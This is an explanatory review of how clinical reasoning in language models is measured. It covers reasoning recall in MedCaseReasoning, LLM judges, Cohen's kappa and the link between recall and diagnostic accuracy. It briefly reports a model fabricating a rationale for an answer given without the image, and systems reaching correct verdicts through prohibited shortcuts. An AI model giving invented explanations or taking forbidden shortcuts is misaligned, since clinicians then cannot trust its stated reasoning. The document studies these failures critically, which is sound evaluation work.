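# Diagnostic accuracy and clinical reasoning in language models: what reasoning recall measures

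## What a correct diagnosis shows and what it leaves open

Language models can name a disease from a description of a patient, and researchers mostly grade them on accuracy, the share of cases with known diagnoses that they get right. Medical licensing exams were the usual test until models began to pass them easily. Some researchers now also grade the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) proposed one way to do this in *MedCaseReasoning*. They built 14,489 diagnostic cases from published case reports, in which doctors describe a patient and explain how they reached the diagnosis. They then measured "reasoning recall", the share of the doctors' written reasons that also appear in the model's reasoning.

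Recall is an attractive proxy for the quality of a model's reasoning because a second language model can compute it automatically. Its validity as a proxy is harder to establish, because a model can reach the correct diagnosis through bad reasoning and because "quality" covers several different things.

### One patient, four answers

In an invented case, a 61-year-old man with long-standing high blood pressure arrives at the emergency department an hour after the onset of sudden, severe chest pain that spreads to his back. His blood pressure is 20 points lower in the left arm than in the right. His first electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, and his first blood test for heart damage are both normal. A CT scan later shows an aortic dissection, a tear in the inner wall of the body's main artery. Four models receive the case without the scan.

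| | Sound reasoning | Unsound reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **Right diagnosis** | **Model A:** Aortic dissection. Sudden pain reaching the back and the difference between the arms both fit a tear. A heart attack is still possible, since early tests can be normal in one. Scan the aorta before giving any blood thinner. | **Model B:** Aortic dissection. Pain that reaches the back occurs only in dissection, and the normal ECG rules out a heart attack. |
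| **Wrong diagnosis** | **Model C:** Heart attack. It is much commoner than dissection, and normal early tests do not exclude it. A narrowed artery could explain the difference between the arms, but so could dissection. Scan the aorta before giving any blood thinner. | **Model D:** Strained muscle. A normal ECG rules out any disease of the heart or the aorta. |

A and B each score a point for accuracy, and C and D score nothing. But both of B's statements are false, because pain from a heart attack can reach the back and a normal first ECG does not exclude one. If the scan had been clean, a doctor relying on B would have had no reason to keep looking for a heart attack, while A had kept that possibility open. C named the wrong disease but asked for the scan that would show the right one.

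A and C worked from a differential diagnosis, the list of diseases that could explain the findings. A clinician rules a disease out when the evidence makes it too unlikely to pursue, and rules it in when the evidence is strong enough to treat it as established. Few findings are enough on their own to do either, and B gave far too much weight to one normal test. Each model's reasoning trace is the text it wrote before its final diagnosis. Some companies show only a summary of the trace or nothing at all, so Wu and colleagues have no recall score for OpenAI's o3, the most accurate model they tested.

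The difference between A and B matters to a clinician because the reasons behind a diagnosis affect what to do next, including which test to order and which drug to withhold. Wu and colleagues point out that physicians also have to explain their reasons for the patient's informed consent, for the medical record and for colleagues, and that faulty reasoning can lead to mismanagement even when the diagnosis is correct. The review *Critique of impure reason* distinguishes the outcome of reasoning from the logic that leads to it, and argues that clinicians need that logic to resolve discrepancies between a model's suggestion and their own. If the doctor suspects a heart attack and the model answers "dissection" without giving reasons, the doctor can do little more than decide whether to trust the model's judgment or their own.

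Both mismatches in the table occur with real models. *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* describes one case in which Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, reached a wrong answer through partly correct reasoning, and another in which flawed reasoning led to the right answer. In *CLExEval*, Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues (2026) had physicians annotate 200 traces from 40 rare diagnostic cases. Some traces included the correct diagnosis but left it out of the final answer, so a grader who read only that answer would mark them as plain failures.

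Researchers can also compare models' reasoning on cases that the models all diagnosed correctly. In *MedGuideX* (2026), practising physicians did this for two models on 30 cases. Both models had 100% accuracy on these cases, so accuracy could not reflect any difference the physicians saw in the models' reasoning.

### Coverage, correctness and faithfulness

Recall measures only whether a piece of reasoning includes the key steps (coverage). People who call reasoning good may also mean that the stated steps are true and relevant (correctness) or that they produced the answer (faithfulness), and recall measures neither.

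An example from Wu and colleagues shows the difference between covering the clinicians' reasons and reaching the correct diagnosis. A patient develops psychosis after a liver transplant for Wilson disease, an inherited disorder in which copper builds up in the body. The published diagnosis is schizophrenia. The reference reasons, taken from the clinicians' own account, rule out three other explanations: a return of Wilson disease, a side effect of the anti-rejection drug tacrolimus, and substance use or some other medical condition. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, covered one of the three and answered "post-liver-transplant psychosis". After training on case reports of this kind, it covered all three and answered schizophrenia.

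So the second trace gets full marks for recall, even though one of its steps is wrong. It rules out rejection of the transplanted liver because tacrolimus levels were low, but tacrolimus is an anti-rejection drug, and too little of it makes rejection more likely. This error doesn't lower the recall score because the judge only checks whether the three reference reasons are present.

Checking whether a model's reasoning is correct requires comparing the model's own statements with the evidence. Reasoning precision is the share of those statements that are correct and relevant. Wu and colleagues chose not to measure it because a case report need not list every good reason, so a statement missing from the report may still be sound. Human graders can judge such a statement on its merits. In *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*, Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) ask whether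 each inference is clinically defensible given the evidence at that point. This test is looser than logical proof and suits medicine better, since most medical inferences are probabilistic. They score completeness separately, and a correct diagnosis with invalid reasoning should score poorly on their scale. Nobody has yet tested whether two raters using the rubric would agree.

Faithfulness differs in that a reader cannot judge it from the text alone. *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) follows Jacovi and Goldberg in defining it as the extent to which an explanation accurately reflects the process that led to the output. Model A's answer could be unfaithful even though every statement in it is true and every key step is present. For example, the model may have picked "dissection" as soon as it processed the mention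 of chest pain spreading to the back, because the two often occur together in textbooks, and the rest of the trace may have had no influence on the answer.

Models can sometimes answer correctly without the evidence a question depends on. For *The Illusion of Readiness*, a Microsoft Research paper, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) removed the images from 175 multiple-choice questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without them. GPT-5 still got 37.7% right, against 20% for random guessing. It may have used memorised questions or cues in the answer options. In one example, when asked to explain an answer it had given without the image, the model fabricated a rationale. To test faithfulness properly, researchers have to alter the evidence or the reasoning trace and see whether the answer changes.

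### Flawed rationales behind correct answers

Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024) brought this problem in medical models to wide attention with *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine*. They tested GPT-4V, the version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that could read images, on 207 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge, a quiz in which each question has a picture and five possible answers. The prompt asked the model to describe the image, recall the relevant medical knowledge, and then reason step by step to a choice. Nine physicians from different specialties graded each part as correct, partially correct or incorrect, referring to the journal's official explanation.

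GPT-4V chose the right answer 81.6% of the time. The physicians, without looking anything up, managed 77.8%, a difference too small to count as statistically significant. But among the model's correct answers, 35.5% came with a flawed rationale, which works out at about 60 of 169. Image descriptions were the weak spot, with flaws in 27.2% of correct answers, against 12.4% for the step-by-step reasoning and 8.9% for medical knowledge. (These overlap, because one answer can be flawed in more than one part.)

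Wu and colleagues later summarised this as GPT-4 giving the correct diagnosis for incorrect reasons in up to a third of clinical scenarios. That claim is stronger than what Jin and colleagues found, because a rationale can contain a flaw that wasn't the reason for the answer. On one question, GPT-4V identified malignant syphilis from several good pieces of evidence but failed to see that two skin lesions, shown at different angles, came from the same disease. On another, it picked the right option without giving a sound reason to exclude a similar-looking eye condition, which is much closer to Model B. The 35.5% includes both kinds of flaw. For diagnosis from text alone, the 12.4% is probably more relevant.

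The grading was also somewhat unreliable. One physician graded each question. When other physicians regraded the 34 internal medicine questions, Cohen's kappa (where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement) was 0.47 for the image descriptions and 0.70 for the reasoning. Physicians who answered more questions correctly tended to find more flaws, so weaker graders may have missed some.

The researchers collected GPT-4V's answers in October 2023 and March 2024, and the model has long been superseded. The pattern persists in newer models, though how common it is depends heavily on the model and on what the grader counts as a fault. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) gave four open models, small enough for a hospital to run itself, questions from the Spanish residency exam and asked for a one-sentence reason for or against every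 option. A larger model then graded those reasons against physicians' published commentaries on 108 questions. Depending on the model, 13% to 38% of the correct answers dismissed at least one wrong option for an unsound reason, and the smallest model did worst. MedGemma-27B correctly chose lung cancer for an ex-smoker whose fingertips had recently become clubbed, but it dismissed pulmonary fibrosis, a classic cause of clubbing, by claiming that it does not usually cause clubbing.

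The models were at least as confident on these answers as on the soundly reasoned ones, so a doctor could not have used confidence to spot them. The percentages are probably somewhat too high, because the grading model sometimes misread a valid reason that negated a negatively worded option, and no physician checked its grades. The four models answered with extended reasoning switched off, so stronger systems may well do better.

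There is less evidence on frontier systems. *ClinEdge* (Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan, 2026) tested seven systems, including ChatGPT 5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, on 32 deliberately difficult patient cases. In one case, where the written history conflicted with the medical image, all seven chose the correct option, but expert graders still failed three of them for misreading the image. This shows that current systems can choose the correct answer despite misreading the evidence, but one case can't show how often this happens.

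In *CliniCARE-Bench*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 systems on a related task, searching hospital records to answer audit questions such as whether staff had followed a protocol. Accuracy ranged from 65.3% to 76.1%. When the researchers stopped crediting correct verdicts that involved a prohibited shortcut, accuracy fell by 4.8 to 14.8 percentage points and the ranking of the systems changed. By contrast, *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) found no large gaps between diagnosis scores and reasoning scores in 3,033 answers from ten models.

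### Reading the scores

Wu and colleagues measure accuracy in two ways. Single-attempt accuracy is the share of cases that a model diagnoses correctly in one try. Ten-attempt accuracy, which they call "10-shot", is the share it diagnoses correctly in at least one of ten tries. They chose ten partly because a differential diagnosis usually lists five to ten candidates. DeepSeek-R1, an open model from early 2025, scored 32.0% on one attempt and 48.0% on ten, and o3 scored 47.0% and 64.5%.

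If every case were equally hard and every try independent, a model with a 32% chance per try would get at least one of ten right 98% of the time (1 − 0.68¹⁰). DeepSeek-R1 did so only 48% of the time, so it must fail repeatedly on the same cases. The ten-attempt figure also overstates how useful a model is in practice, since a doctor with ten answers would still have to work out which one was right.

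Wu and colleagues found a correlation of *r* = 0.710 between models' accuracy and their recall. The coefficient *r* runs from −1 to 1. At 1 the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, at 0 there is no straight-line relation, and at −1 the points lie exactly on a falling line. Squaring 0.710 gives about 0.50, so a straight line through the points accounts for roughly half of the variation in accuracy between models.

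The correlation's *p*-value is 0.0485. If recall and performance were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, would occur by chance about 5% of the time. The result is just under the conventional 5% threshold for significance. A *p*-value is not the probability that the relation is real, and a low one does not show that better reasoning causes better diagnosis.

Each point in this correlation is one model's average over many cases, so the correlation is model-level. A case-level correlation, in which each point is one model's answer to one case, could give a different result. For example, a strong model might have high average recall and accuracy but write its fullest traces on the cases it gets wrong, where it has worked through every alternative without settling on the right one.

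## How reasoning recall is computed

Wu and colleagues used language models at almost every step of computing recall: to turn published case reports into test cases, extract the reference reasons, discard poor cases and check each trace against the reasons. Physicians then checked samples of the results. A mistake at any of these steps can raise or lower a model's recall without any change in its reasoning.

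### From case reports to reference reasons

Doctors usually write a case report because a patient had a rare disease or a confusing set of symptoms. Wu and colleagues began with 98,994 reports, published between January 2005 and April 2025, from the open-access part of PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers. They kept the 28,313 that contained the word "differential", since the others were unlikely to discuss competing diagnoses.

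Wu and colleagues used OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model they could afford to run at this scale, to rewrite each report as a teaching case. The case presentation contains what the doctors knew before they had a working diagnosis, and it must stop before anything that reveals the answer. A numbered list of reasons and the name of the disease follow. They instructed o4-mini to list every alternative diagnosis mentioned in the report, with the grounds for considering or excluding it, and to support each entry with a quotation from the report. These entries are the reference reasons.

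This way of building the list affects what recall measures. Wu and colleagues print three of the lists, which contain eight reasons in total. Seven are reasons to reject a rival disease, and only one directly supports the final diagnosis. If the other lists are similar, a model's recall depends mostly on whether it names the same alternatives as the doctors and rejects them for the same reasons.

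o4-mini also graded the reports. Wu and colleagues removed those that described the patient too sketchily, discussed fewer than two plausible alternatives or never stated a final diagnosis, and 19,428 remained. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, then compared each rewritten case with its source. It flagged invented details, presentations that gave away the answer, and reasons that relied on information missing from the presentation. Wu and colleagues brought in a separate model here in case o4-mini had blind spots. Removing every flagged case left 14,489.

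They set aside 897 of these for testing, all of which o4-mini had scored at least 4 out of 5 both for how openly the doctors explained their reasoning and for how far the diagnosis depended on combining several findings. The test cases are therefore harder than average and unusually well explained. This suits a measure that needs written reasons to match against, but everyday hospital notes would often contain far fewer of them.

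Four board-certified US physicians reviewed 100 randomly chosen cases, spending 10 to 20 minutes on each. They found no invented details in 98% of the cases. They judged the final diagnosis to be faithful to the report and reasonable to infer from the presentation in 92%, and the reasons to be faithful and clinically relevant in 93%. In the 8% where the diagnosis fell short, even a good diagnostician may not have been able to infer it from the presentation. The physicians were not asked whether any reasons were missing, so a case could have passed even if o4-mini had overlooked half the reasons in the report.

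The filters also let some flawed cases through, including the one that Wu and colleagues print in full. A mammogram of a 47-year-old woman shows suspicious calcium deposits in one breast, and a needle biopsy finds an early cancer still confined to the milk ducts. The presentation ends with her decision to have the breast removed. The answer is sebaceous carcinoma, a cancer whose cells resemble those of the skin's oil glands. Both reference reasons depend on how the tumour cells look under a microscope, one on their oil-gland features and the other on a stain for glycogen, a stored form of sugar. The presentation mentions neither finding, although Gemini's instructions ruled out such reasons. A model could cover them only by thinking of the disease unprompted and reciting how textbooks distinguish it from other possible diagnoses.

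### The formula

For a single case, Wu and colleagues write *R* for the set of reference reasons, *T* for the set of reasons in the trace and *c* for the recall:

*c* = |*R* ∩ *T*| / |*R*|

The symbol ∩ picks out what two sets have in common, and the vertical bars count the members of a set. A model's reasoning recall, *RR*, is the average of *c* over all *n* cases:

*RR* = (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₙ) / *n*

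In the Wilson disease case, |*R*| is 3. Llama-3.1-8B wrote that the brain scan showed no copper deposits and that the patient's copper metabolism was normal, which matched one reason, so its recall was 1/3, or 33%. After training, it matched all three, so its recall was 100%.

A trace gets either full credit or no credit for each reason. The clinicians ruled out the anti-rejection drug tacrolimus as the cause of the psychosis because its level in the blood had not risen beforehand and the psychosis continued after the level fell. The trained model's trace, as Wu and colleagues print it, gives only the low level as grounds for excluding the drug, but it still received full credit.

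The lists of reference reasons are short, averaging about 2.7 reasons per case in the 33 cases that a physician later checked (89 reasons in total). On a list of three, the decision on a single reason changes the case's score by 33 percentage points, so recall on one case is a very coarse measure. The average over hundreds of cases is much steadier.

Because *RR* is averaged over cases, a reason on a short list counts for more than a reason on a long one. If a model covers one of two reasons in one case and all six in another, its *RR* is 75%, the average of 50% and 100%, even though it covered seven of the eight reasons, or 88%.

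Within a case, every reason counts equally, whether or not it settles the diagnosis. *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* introduced MedThink-Bench, a set of 500 medical questions with expert-written solutions and scoring that resembles recall. One question asks which bacterium most likely caused pneumonia in a stroke patient who had been in hospital for a week. Llama-3.3-70B scored two out of three for reasoning because it covered two of the experts' three steps, recognising that the infection was bacterial and that the patient probably caught it in hospital. It missed the step that decides the answer, which is that *Staphylococcus aureus* is the most common cause in patients like this one, and it chose a different bacterium.

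Dividing by the number of reasons in the trace, |*T*|, would instead measure precision against the doctors' list. Wu and colleagues avoided this because it would penalise a model for sound reasons that the doctors left out. Suppose a report gives three reasons, and a model's trace makes ten true and relevant statements, three of which match the report. Precision would be 30% and recall 100%. An incomplete list affects recall less, since a model simply gets no credit for good reasons missing from it.

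But recall would also stay at 100% if the seven extra statements were false. Writing more can therefore raise a model's recall but never lower it, and Wu and colleagues found that models with longer traces tended to have higher recall.

### Which trace counts

Wu and colleagues had each model answer every case ten times, with a setting that makes the answers vary, and scored one of the ten traces. They picked it at random from the traces that led to a correct answer or, if there were none, used the trace of an incorrect answer.

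A model's recall therefore doesn't measure the coverage a user should expect from a single attempt. DeepSeek-R1 gives the correct diagnosis in 32.0% of single attempts, but the rule selects a correct trace in 48.0% of cases, which is the model's ten-attempt accuracy. If correct traces cover more of the doctors' reasons than incorrect ones do, the rule raises recall.

The size of the increase depends on how many more of the reasons correct traces cover than incorrect ones. Suppose, hypothetically, that every model covers 60% of the reasons when it is right and 40% when it is wrong. The rule then raises recall by 0.2 times the difference between ten-attempt and single-attempt accuracy. That is 3.2 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 (16.0 × 0.2) and about 2.3 points for Qwen-2.5-7B, a small general-purpose model (11.3 × 0.2). These increases are modest, but they make recall depend partly on ten-attempt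 accuracy, which would strengthen any correlation between the two.

Scoring the first trace for every case, or all ten, would have been simpler and would have kept the choice of trace independent of whether the answer was correct. Scoring all ten would also have shown how much a model's coverage varies between attempts at the same case.

### The scores

Wu and colleagues could compute recall for six models that they had not trained themselves.

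| Model | Reasoning recall | Single-attempt accuracy | Ten-attempt accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 64.2% | 32.0% | 48.0% |
| QwQ-32B | 59.0% | 27.2% | 39.8% |
| m1-7b-23k | 49.5% | 15.5% | 29.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.1% | 16.1% | 33.2% |
| MedReason-8B | 40.7% | 24.8% | 38.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 32.4% | 17.4% | 28.7% |

QwQ-32B is a mid-sized reasoning model from Alibaba, and m1-7b-23k and MedReason-8B are small models trained for medical reasoning. Even the best of the six models missed more than a third of the doctors' reasons. Most of the recall scores have 95% confidence intervals of two or three points on either side. The exception is m1-7b-23k, whose interval runs from 44.0% to 55.1%, possibly because its score came from far fewer cases than the others.

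MedReason-8B is the exception. Its developers made it by training Llama-3.1-8B on medical reasoning written by another language model. Its diagnostic accuracy on a single attempt was 8.7 points higher than Llama's, but it covered fewer of the doctors' reasons.

Wu and colleagues found that the most common omissions from the traces were candidate diseases and findings that count against a common disease. In one case, the patient had adult-onset Still's disease, an inflammatory illness that causes fevers and a rash, but m1-7b-23k answered Rocky Mountain spotted fever, an infection spread by ticks. The doctors had ruled out that infection because the rash was salmon-coloured and got worse as the fever spiked. The model's trace lacked this argument, and the omission is clearly connected to the wrong answer.

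The table omits OpenAI's o3 because its full reasoning trace is unavailable. Wu and colleagues could have prompted it to write out its reasoning before answering, but they point out that the fuller reasoning behind its diagnosis would still have been hidden. A score for the visible text would have measured something different from the scores in the table.

*MedGuideX*, by contrast, reports recall for a closed model. On the same benchmark, GPT-5.0's written rationales covered 50.78% of the reference reasons, against 62.77% for MedGuideX-9B, a small open model trained on clinical guidelines. This is a fair comparison of how much of the doctors' reasoning each model shows the reader. It is weaker evidence of how thoroughly GPT-5.0 considered the case, because its hidden reasoning may have included reasons that it left out of a short explanation. For the same reason, neither figure should be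 ranked with those in the table above.

The accuracy scores, at least, do not seem to result from how o4-mini rewrote the reports. Wu and colleagues also tested the models on 302 diagnostic cases that they extracted by hand from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. With ten attempts, o3 scored 62.3% on these cases and DeepSeek-R1 scored 43.7%, each within five points of its score on the main test. The smaller models did considerably worse on them than on the main test. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, fell from 33.2% to 21.2%.

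*MedGuideX* also has the newest accuracy scores available for the 897 test cases, published in May 2026. GPT-5.0 diagnosed 54.96% of the cases correctly, followed by DeepSeek-V4 (52.51%), MedGuideX-9B (41.36%), Claude Haiku 4.5 (40.02%) and Kimi-2.6 (23.63%). The nearest comparison is o3's single-attempt accuracy of 47.0% a year earlier. None of these is the strongest model its developer now offers, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the best current systems perform.

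Some of the scores look wrong for reasons unrelated to medicine. Kimi-2.6, a large model, scored 9 points below Qwen3.5-9B, the small model from which MedGuideX-9B was built. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only 48% on a set of licensing-exam questions where GPT-5.0 scored 87%. Failures to follow the required answer format could produce such results. MedReason-8B, which appears in both papers, scored 27.76% here and 24.8% in Wu and colleagues' paper, so the two sets of scores are close but not interchangeable. Newer models may also have an advantage unrelated to skill, because every case comes from an open-access article that could have been in their training data.

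MedCaseReasoning is still difficult compared with other medical benchmarks. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 models on a suite of 30 medical benchmarks and gave the open-ended tasks to a selection of the stronger models. MedCaseReasoning was among the hardest of those tasks. *Medmarks* used 500 cases rather than 897 and a different model to grade the diagnoses, so its scores are not directly comparable with the others either.

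### The judge against a physician

Wu and colleagues used two LLM judges, which are separate language models, to decide whether a diagnosis was correct and whether the reference reasons were present. For accuracy, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini compared the model's diagnosis with the true one and answered yes or no. For recall, o4-mini received the reference reasons and the trace. It copied word for word any statements in the trace that gave an equivalent justification for the diagnosis, or left the entry blank if there were none.

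The copying is a sensible precaution because anyone who doubts a decision can see which sentence earned the credit. Breaking the task into yes-or-no decisions probably helps too. Jiang and colleagues describe CheckEval, a study of twelve judge models in which replacing broad ratings with yes-or-no checklists raised average agreement between judges by 0.45.

The instructions are lenient about what counts as a match. In one example, the reference reason is that the patient has a fever, and the trace attributes the fever to a viral infection. The judge is instructed to count this as a match, and the prompt does not require that the patient actually have a viral infection. A model can therefore get credit for noticing the right finding even if it explains the finding wrongly.

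o4-mini also wrote the lists of reasons that it was later matching against. If it tends to misread a certain kind of argument, it could make the same mistake both times, and a check of the matching alone would not necessarily reveal it.

To test the judge, Wu and colleagues randomly sampled 33 cases across all the models and asked a board-certified physician to review each of the judge's 89 decisions. The physician agreed with 84 of them, or 94.4%. All five errors fell in two cases, so the sample is less informative than 89 independent decisions would be. One or two more cases like those two would have changed the result noticeably.

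The physician was also checking decisions that the judge had already made. People tend to accept a plausible answer they are shown, so the physician and the judge might have agreed less often if they had read the traces independently. With only one physician, there is no way to tell how often two doctors would have disagreed about the same traces.

Some agreement would also have happened by luck. Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

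κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, 0.944, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater marks a reason as present. Wu and colleagues don't report how many of the 89 reasons were present, so calculating *p*ₑ requires an assumption. If the judge and the physician each mark half of the reasons as present, they would both answer yes by chance 25% of the time and both answer no another 25%, so *p*ₑ is 0.5 and κ is 0.444 / 0.5, or 0.89. If each marks 80% as present, *p*ₑ rises to 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and κ falls to 0.82. If each marks 95% as present, κ is only 0.41, although the raw agreement is the same. κ falls because, when nearly every answer is yes, a judge that answers yes without reading the trace would usually agree with the physician.

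The κ of 0.89 is probably the closest estimate. The sample came from all nine models that Wu and colleagues tested, including three they had trained, and the average recall across those models is 49%. The calculation assumes that the judge and the physician say yes equally often, but κ would still be about 0.89 if all five errors had been in the same direction.

The judge's five mistakes in 89 would make recall in the sample 5.6 points too high if they all credited reasons that weren't there, or 5.6 points too low if they all missed reasons that were. An error shared by every model would not change their ranking. But DeepSeek-R1 leads QwQ-32B by only 5.2 points, so the judge could affect their order if it made more mistakes on one model's traces than on the other's. A sample of 33 cases spread over nine models is too small to rule that out.

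### How far raw agreement can mislead

Researchers often validate an LLM judge by reporting only raw agreement, without correcting for chance. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured how much this correction matters. They ran 21 judge models, including several from early 2026, on three collections of paired answers and compared about 541,000 judgments with the collections' labels.

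The gap between raw agreement and kappa was largest on MT-Bench, where experts had marked which of two chatbot answers was better or called a tie. Raw agreement there was 33.8 to 41.3 percentage points higher than kappa, depending on the judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the judges, had raw agreement of 84.9% and a kappa of 0.511. The gap averaged 23.7 points on JudgeBench, whose labels reflect objective correctness, and 10.2 points on RewardBench, which pairs a preferred answer with a rejected one. Jiang and colleagues cite the range of 33 to 41 points as though it applied to judges generally, but it comes from MT-Bench alone.

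Even on MT-Bench, chance agreement can't account for the whole gap. Rearranging the formula for kappa gives

*p*ₒ − κ = (1 − *p*ₒ) × *p*ₑ / (1 − *p*ₑ)

so the gap depends on how often the judge is wrong and on how much agreement chance would produce. Norman and colleagues put chance agreement on MT-Bench at about one third, because there are three possible labels. With raw agreement of 85%, that would make kappa 0.78, whereas they report about 0.48. The likeliest explanation is that their raw figure leaves out the pairs that the human experts called ties, while kappa includes them. If so, much of the gap comes from comparing two different sets of items, and ties are probably where the judges struggle most.

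For a yes-or-no task with evenly split answers, *p*ₑ is 0.5 and the gap between raw agreement and kappa equals the judge's error rate. RewardBench and JudgeBench roughly fit this pattern. For Wu and colleagues' judge, the gap would be 5.6 points if half of the reasons are present, or 12 points if 80% are. The audit therefore supports reporting kappa, but it does not justify subtracting 30 or 40 points from the 94.4%. None of its three collections is medical or involves checking a text against a list.

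The same paper also found that a judge's rank on one task was a poor guide to its rank on another, which applies more directly to recall. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, came 5th of 21 by kappa on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench. Testing the judge on the actual task, as Wu and colleagues did, is therefore more useful than choosing one with a good general record.

The audit also shows that a consistent judge isn't necessarily correct. When Norman and colleagues ran the same items repeatedly, Qwen 3 8B reproduced its verdicts almost perfectly, with a reliability of 0.992. Yet it had the strongest position bias of all the judges, so its choice depended heavily on which answer came first. Likewise, if o4-mini gave the same recall score on a second run, that would show only that it repeated its decisions, including any wrong ones.

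Medical evaluations show similar gaps. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) describes a study in which raw agreement between a judge and human experts was 0.80 and kappa was 0.59, about what the formula gives for evenly split answers. In another study, a judge's agreement was 0.83 when matching at least one expert was enough, but 0.51 against the experts' majority view. Some of that drop was inevitable, because matching any one of several people is easier than matching most of them. Still, a judge's apparent quality can depend heavily on whose opinion counts as correct, and Wu and colleagues had only one physician's opinion.

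### What the judge receives and which model it is

Wu and colleagues gave their judge a list of reasons to look for. *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* has the best evidence that this helps. Medical experts scored the reasoning of twelve models on MedThink-Bench, and the researchers compared those scores with automatic ones. One version of the LLM judge checked which of the experts' solution steps each model had covered. The other rated the model's reasoning without seeing those steps.

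When the judge had the reference steps, its scores correlated with the experts' at 0.68 to 0.87. Without them, the correlation was only 0.01 to 0.27, and the judge scored every model far too high, between 0.823 and 0.907, while the experts' scores ranged from 0.453 to 0.759. Automatic measures of wording similarity did little better, with correlations from −0.17 to 0.45.

This strongly supports scoring against a written list, but the experts on MedThink-Bench wrote their own solution steps and agreed on them as a group, whereas o4-mini extracted the reasons in MedCaseReasoning from articles written for another purpose. Correlation is also a weaker test than agreement, as Jiang and colleagues note when they call the result promising rather than settled. A judge that scored every answer 0.2 higher than the experts did would correlate perfectly with them and still be wrong every time. Here the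 average scores were close as well. MedGemma-27B averaged 0.759 from the experts and 0.769 from the judge, and Med42-70B, the weakest model, averaged 0.453 from the experts and 0.482 from the judge.

Errors in the reference list can also cause problems. Warner and colleagues found that some recent judge models have enough medical knowledge to correct poor reference answers, and they describe this as both a benefit and an issue. The correction may be medically right, but the score then no longer measures agreement with the doctors who treated the patient.

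The choice of judge model can affect the score more than any other part of the procedure. In the MedThink-Bench study, ten models graded one set of traces, written by Llama-3.3-70B, against the same reference steps. The seven larger judges gave average scores from 0.52 to 0.55, while the three small ones, with between 1 and 8 billion parameters, gave averages from 0.70 to 0.89. Small judges probably have trouble distinguishing a real match from a passage on the same subject, and count both as matches.

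A research group that used a small judge to save money could therefore report a recall of 89% for traces that a better judge would score near 53%. o4-mini was not among the ten judges, but its 94.4% agreement with the physician suggests that it is comparable to the larger ones. Any LLM judge already saves considerable time. Human grading on MedThink-Bench took 3,708 minutes on average, or about 62 hours, while a judge with 70 billion parameters needed 311 minutes.

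The wording of the prompt had a smaller effect. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini five wordings of the same instructions, and the average score for the Llama traces ranged from 0.538 to 0.567. That 2.9-point range is more than half of DeepSeek-R1's lead over QwQ-32B in recall, which is a good reason not to compare recall scores across papers unless they used the same judge and instructions.

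## Whether models with higher recall diagnose better

Wu and colleagues took the correlation of 0.710 between recall and accuracy as a sign that recall could serve as "a proxy for model performance itself". The correlation is probably real, but it is based on very few models, and its size depends heavily on which ones are included.

### Which models went into the correlation

Wu and colleagues don't state how many models the correlation covers. They measured recall for six models that they had not trained themselves and for three that they had fine-tuned on case reports, so a reader might assume that the number is six or nine. The *p*-value rules out both. For a correlation *r* across *n* models, the test statistic is

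*t* = *r* √(*n* − 2) / √(1 − *r*²)

and the *p*-value depends only on *t* and *n*. With *r* = 0.710, six models would give a *p*-value of about 0.11 and nine would give about 0.03. Eight give 0.0485, the published figure.

The missing model is almost certainly m1-7b-23k. Recalculating the correlation from the published scores, using ten-attempt accuracy, gives exactly 0.710 when m1-7b-23k is left out, and between 0.42 and 0.66 when any one of the other eight models is left out instead. The table shows this and other recalculated correlations, of which only the first appears in the paper. For the fine-tuned versions of MedReason-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, the calculations use recall of 52.2%, 48.5% and 48.6%, and ten-attempt accuracy of 50.1%, 47.9% and 42.5%, respectively.

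| Models | Recall and ten-attempt accuracy | Recall and single-attempt accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Eight, without m1-7b-23k | 0.71 (*p* = 0.05) | 0.77 (*p* = 0.03) |
| All nine | 0.61 (*p* = 0.08) | 0.65 (*p* = 0.06) |
| Six that Wu and colleagues did not train | 0.77 (*p* = 0.08) | 0.69 (*p* = 0.13) |

Wu and colleagues don't mention leaving out m1-7b-23k, and with all nine models the result is no longer significant at the 5% level. They may have had a good reason to leave it out, since its recall score is much less precise than the others.

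The difference between *p*-values of 0.05 and 0.08 matters little, because they are nearly the same strength of evidence. The bigger problem is that eight models are too few to establish much. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.01 to 0.94, so the data are compatible with almost no relation and with a nearly perfect one. One model, Qwen-2.5-7B, also has a lot of influence on the result. It has the lowest recall and the lowest accuracy of the eight, and the correlation among the other seven is 0.49.

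Even at face value, a correlation of 0.71 makes recall only a rough guide to accuracy. The nine models form 36 pairs, and in 26 of them the model with higher recall also has higher ten-attempt accuracy. About 18 would be expected by chance. For the eight models, a straight line based on recall predicts ten-attempt accuracy with a typical error of about 6 percentage points, compared with about 8 for guessing the average every time.

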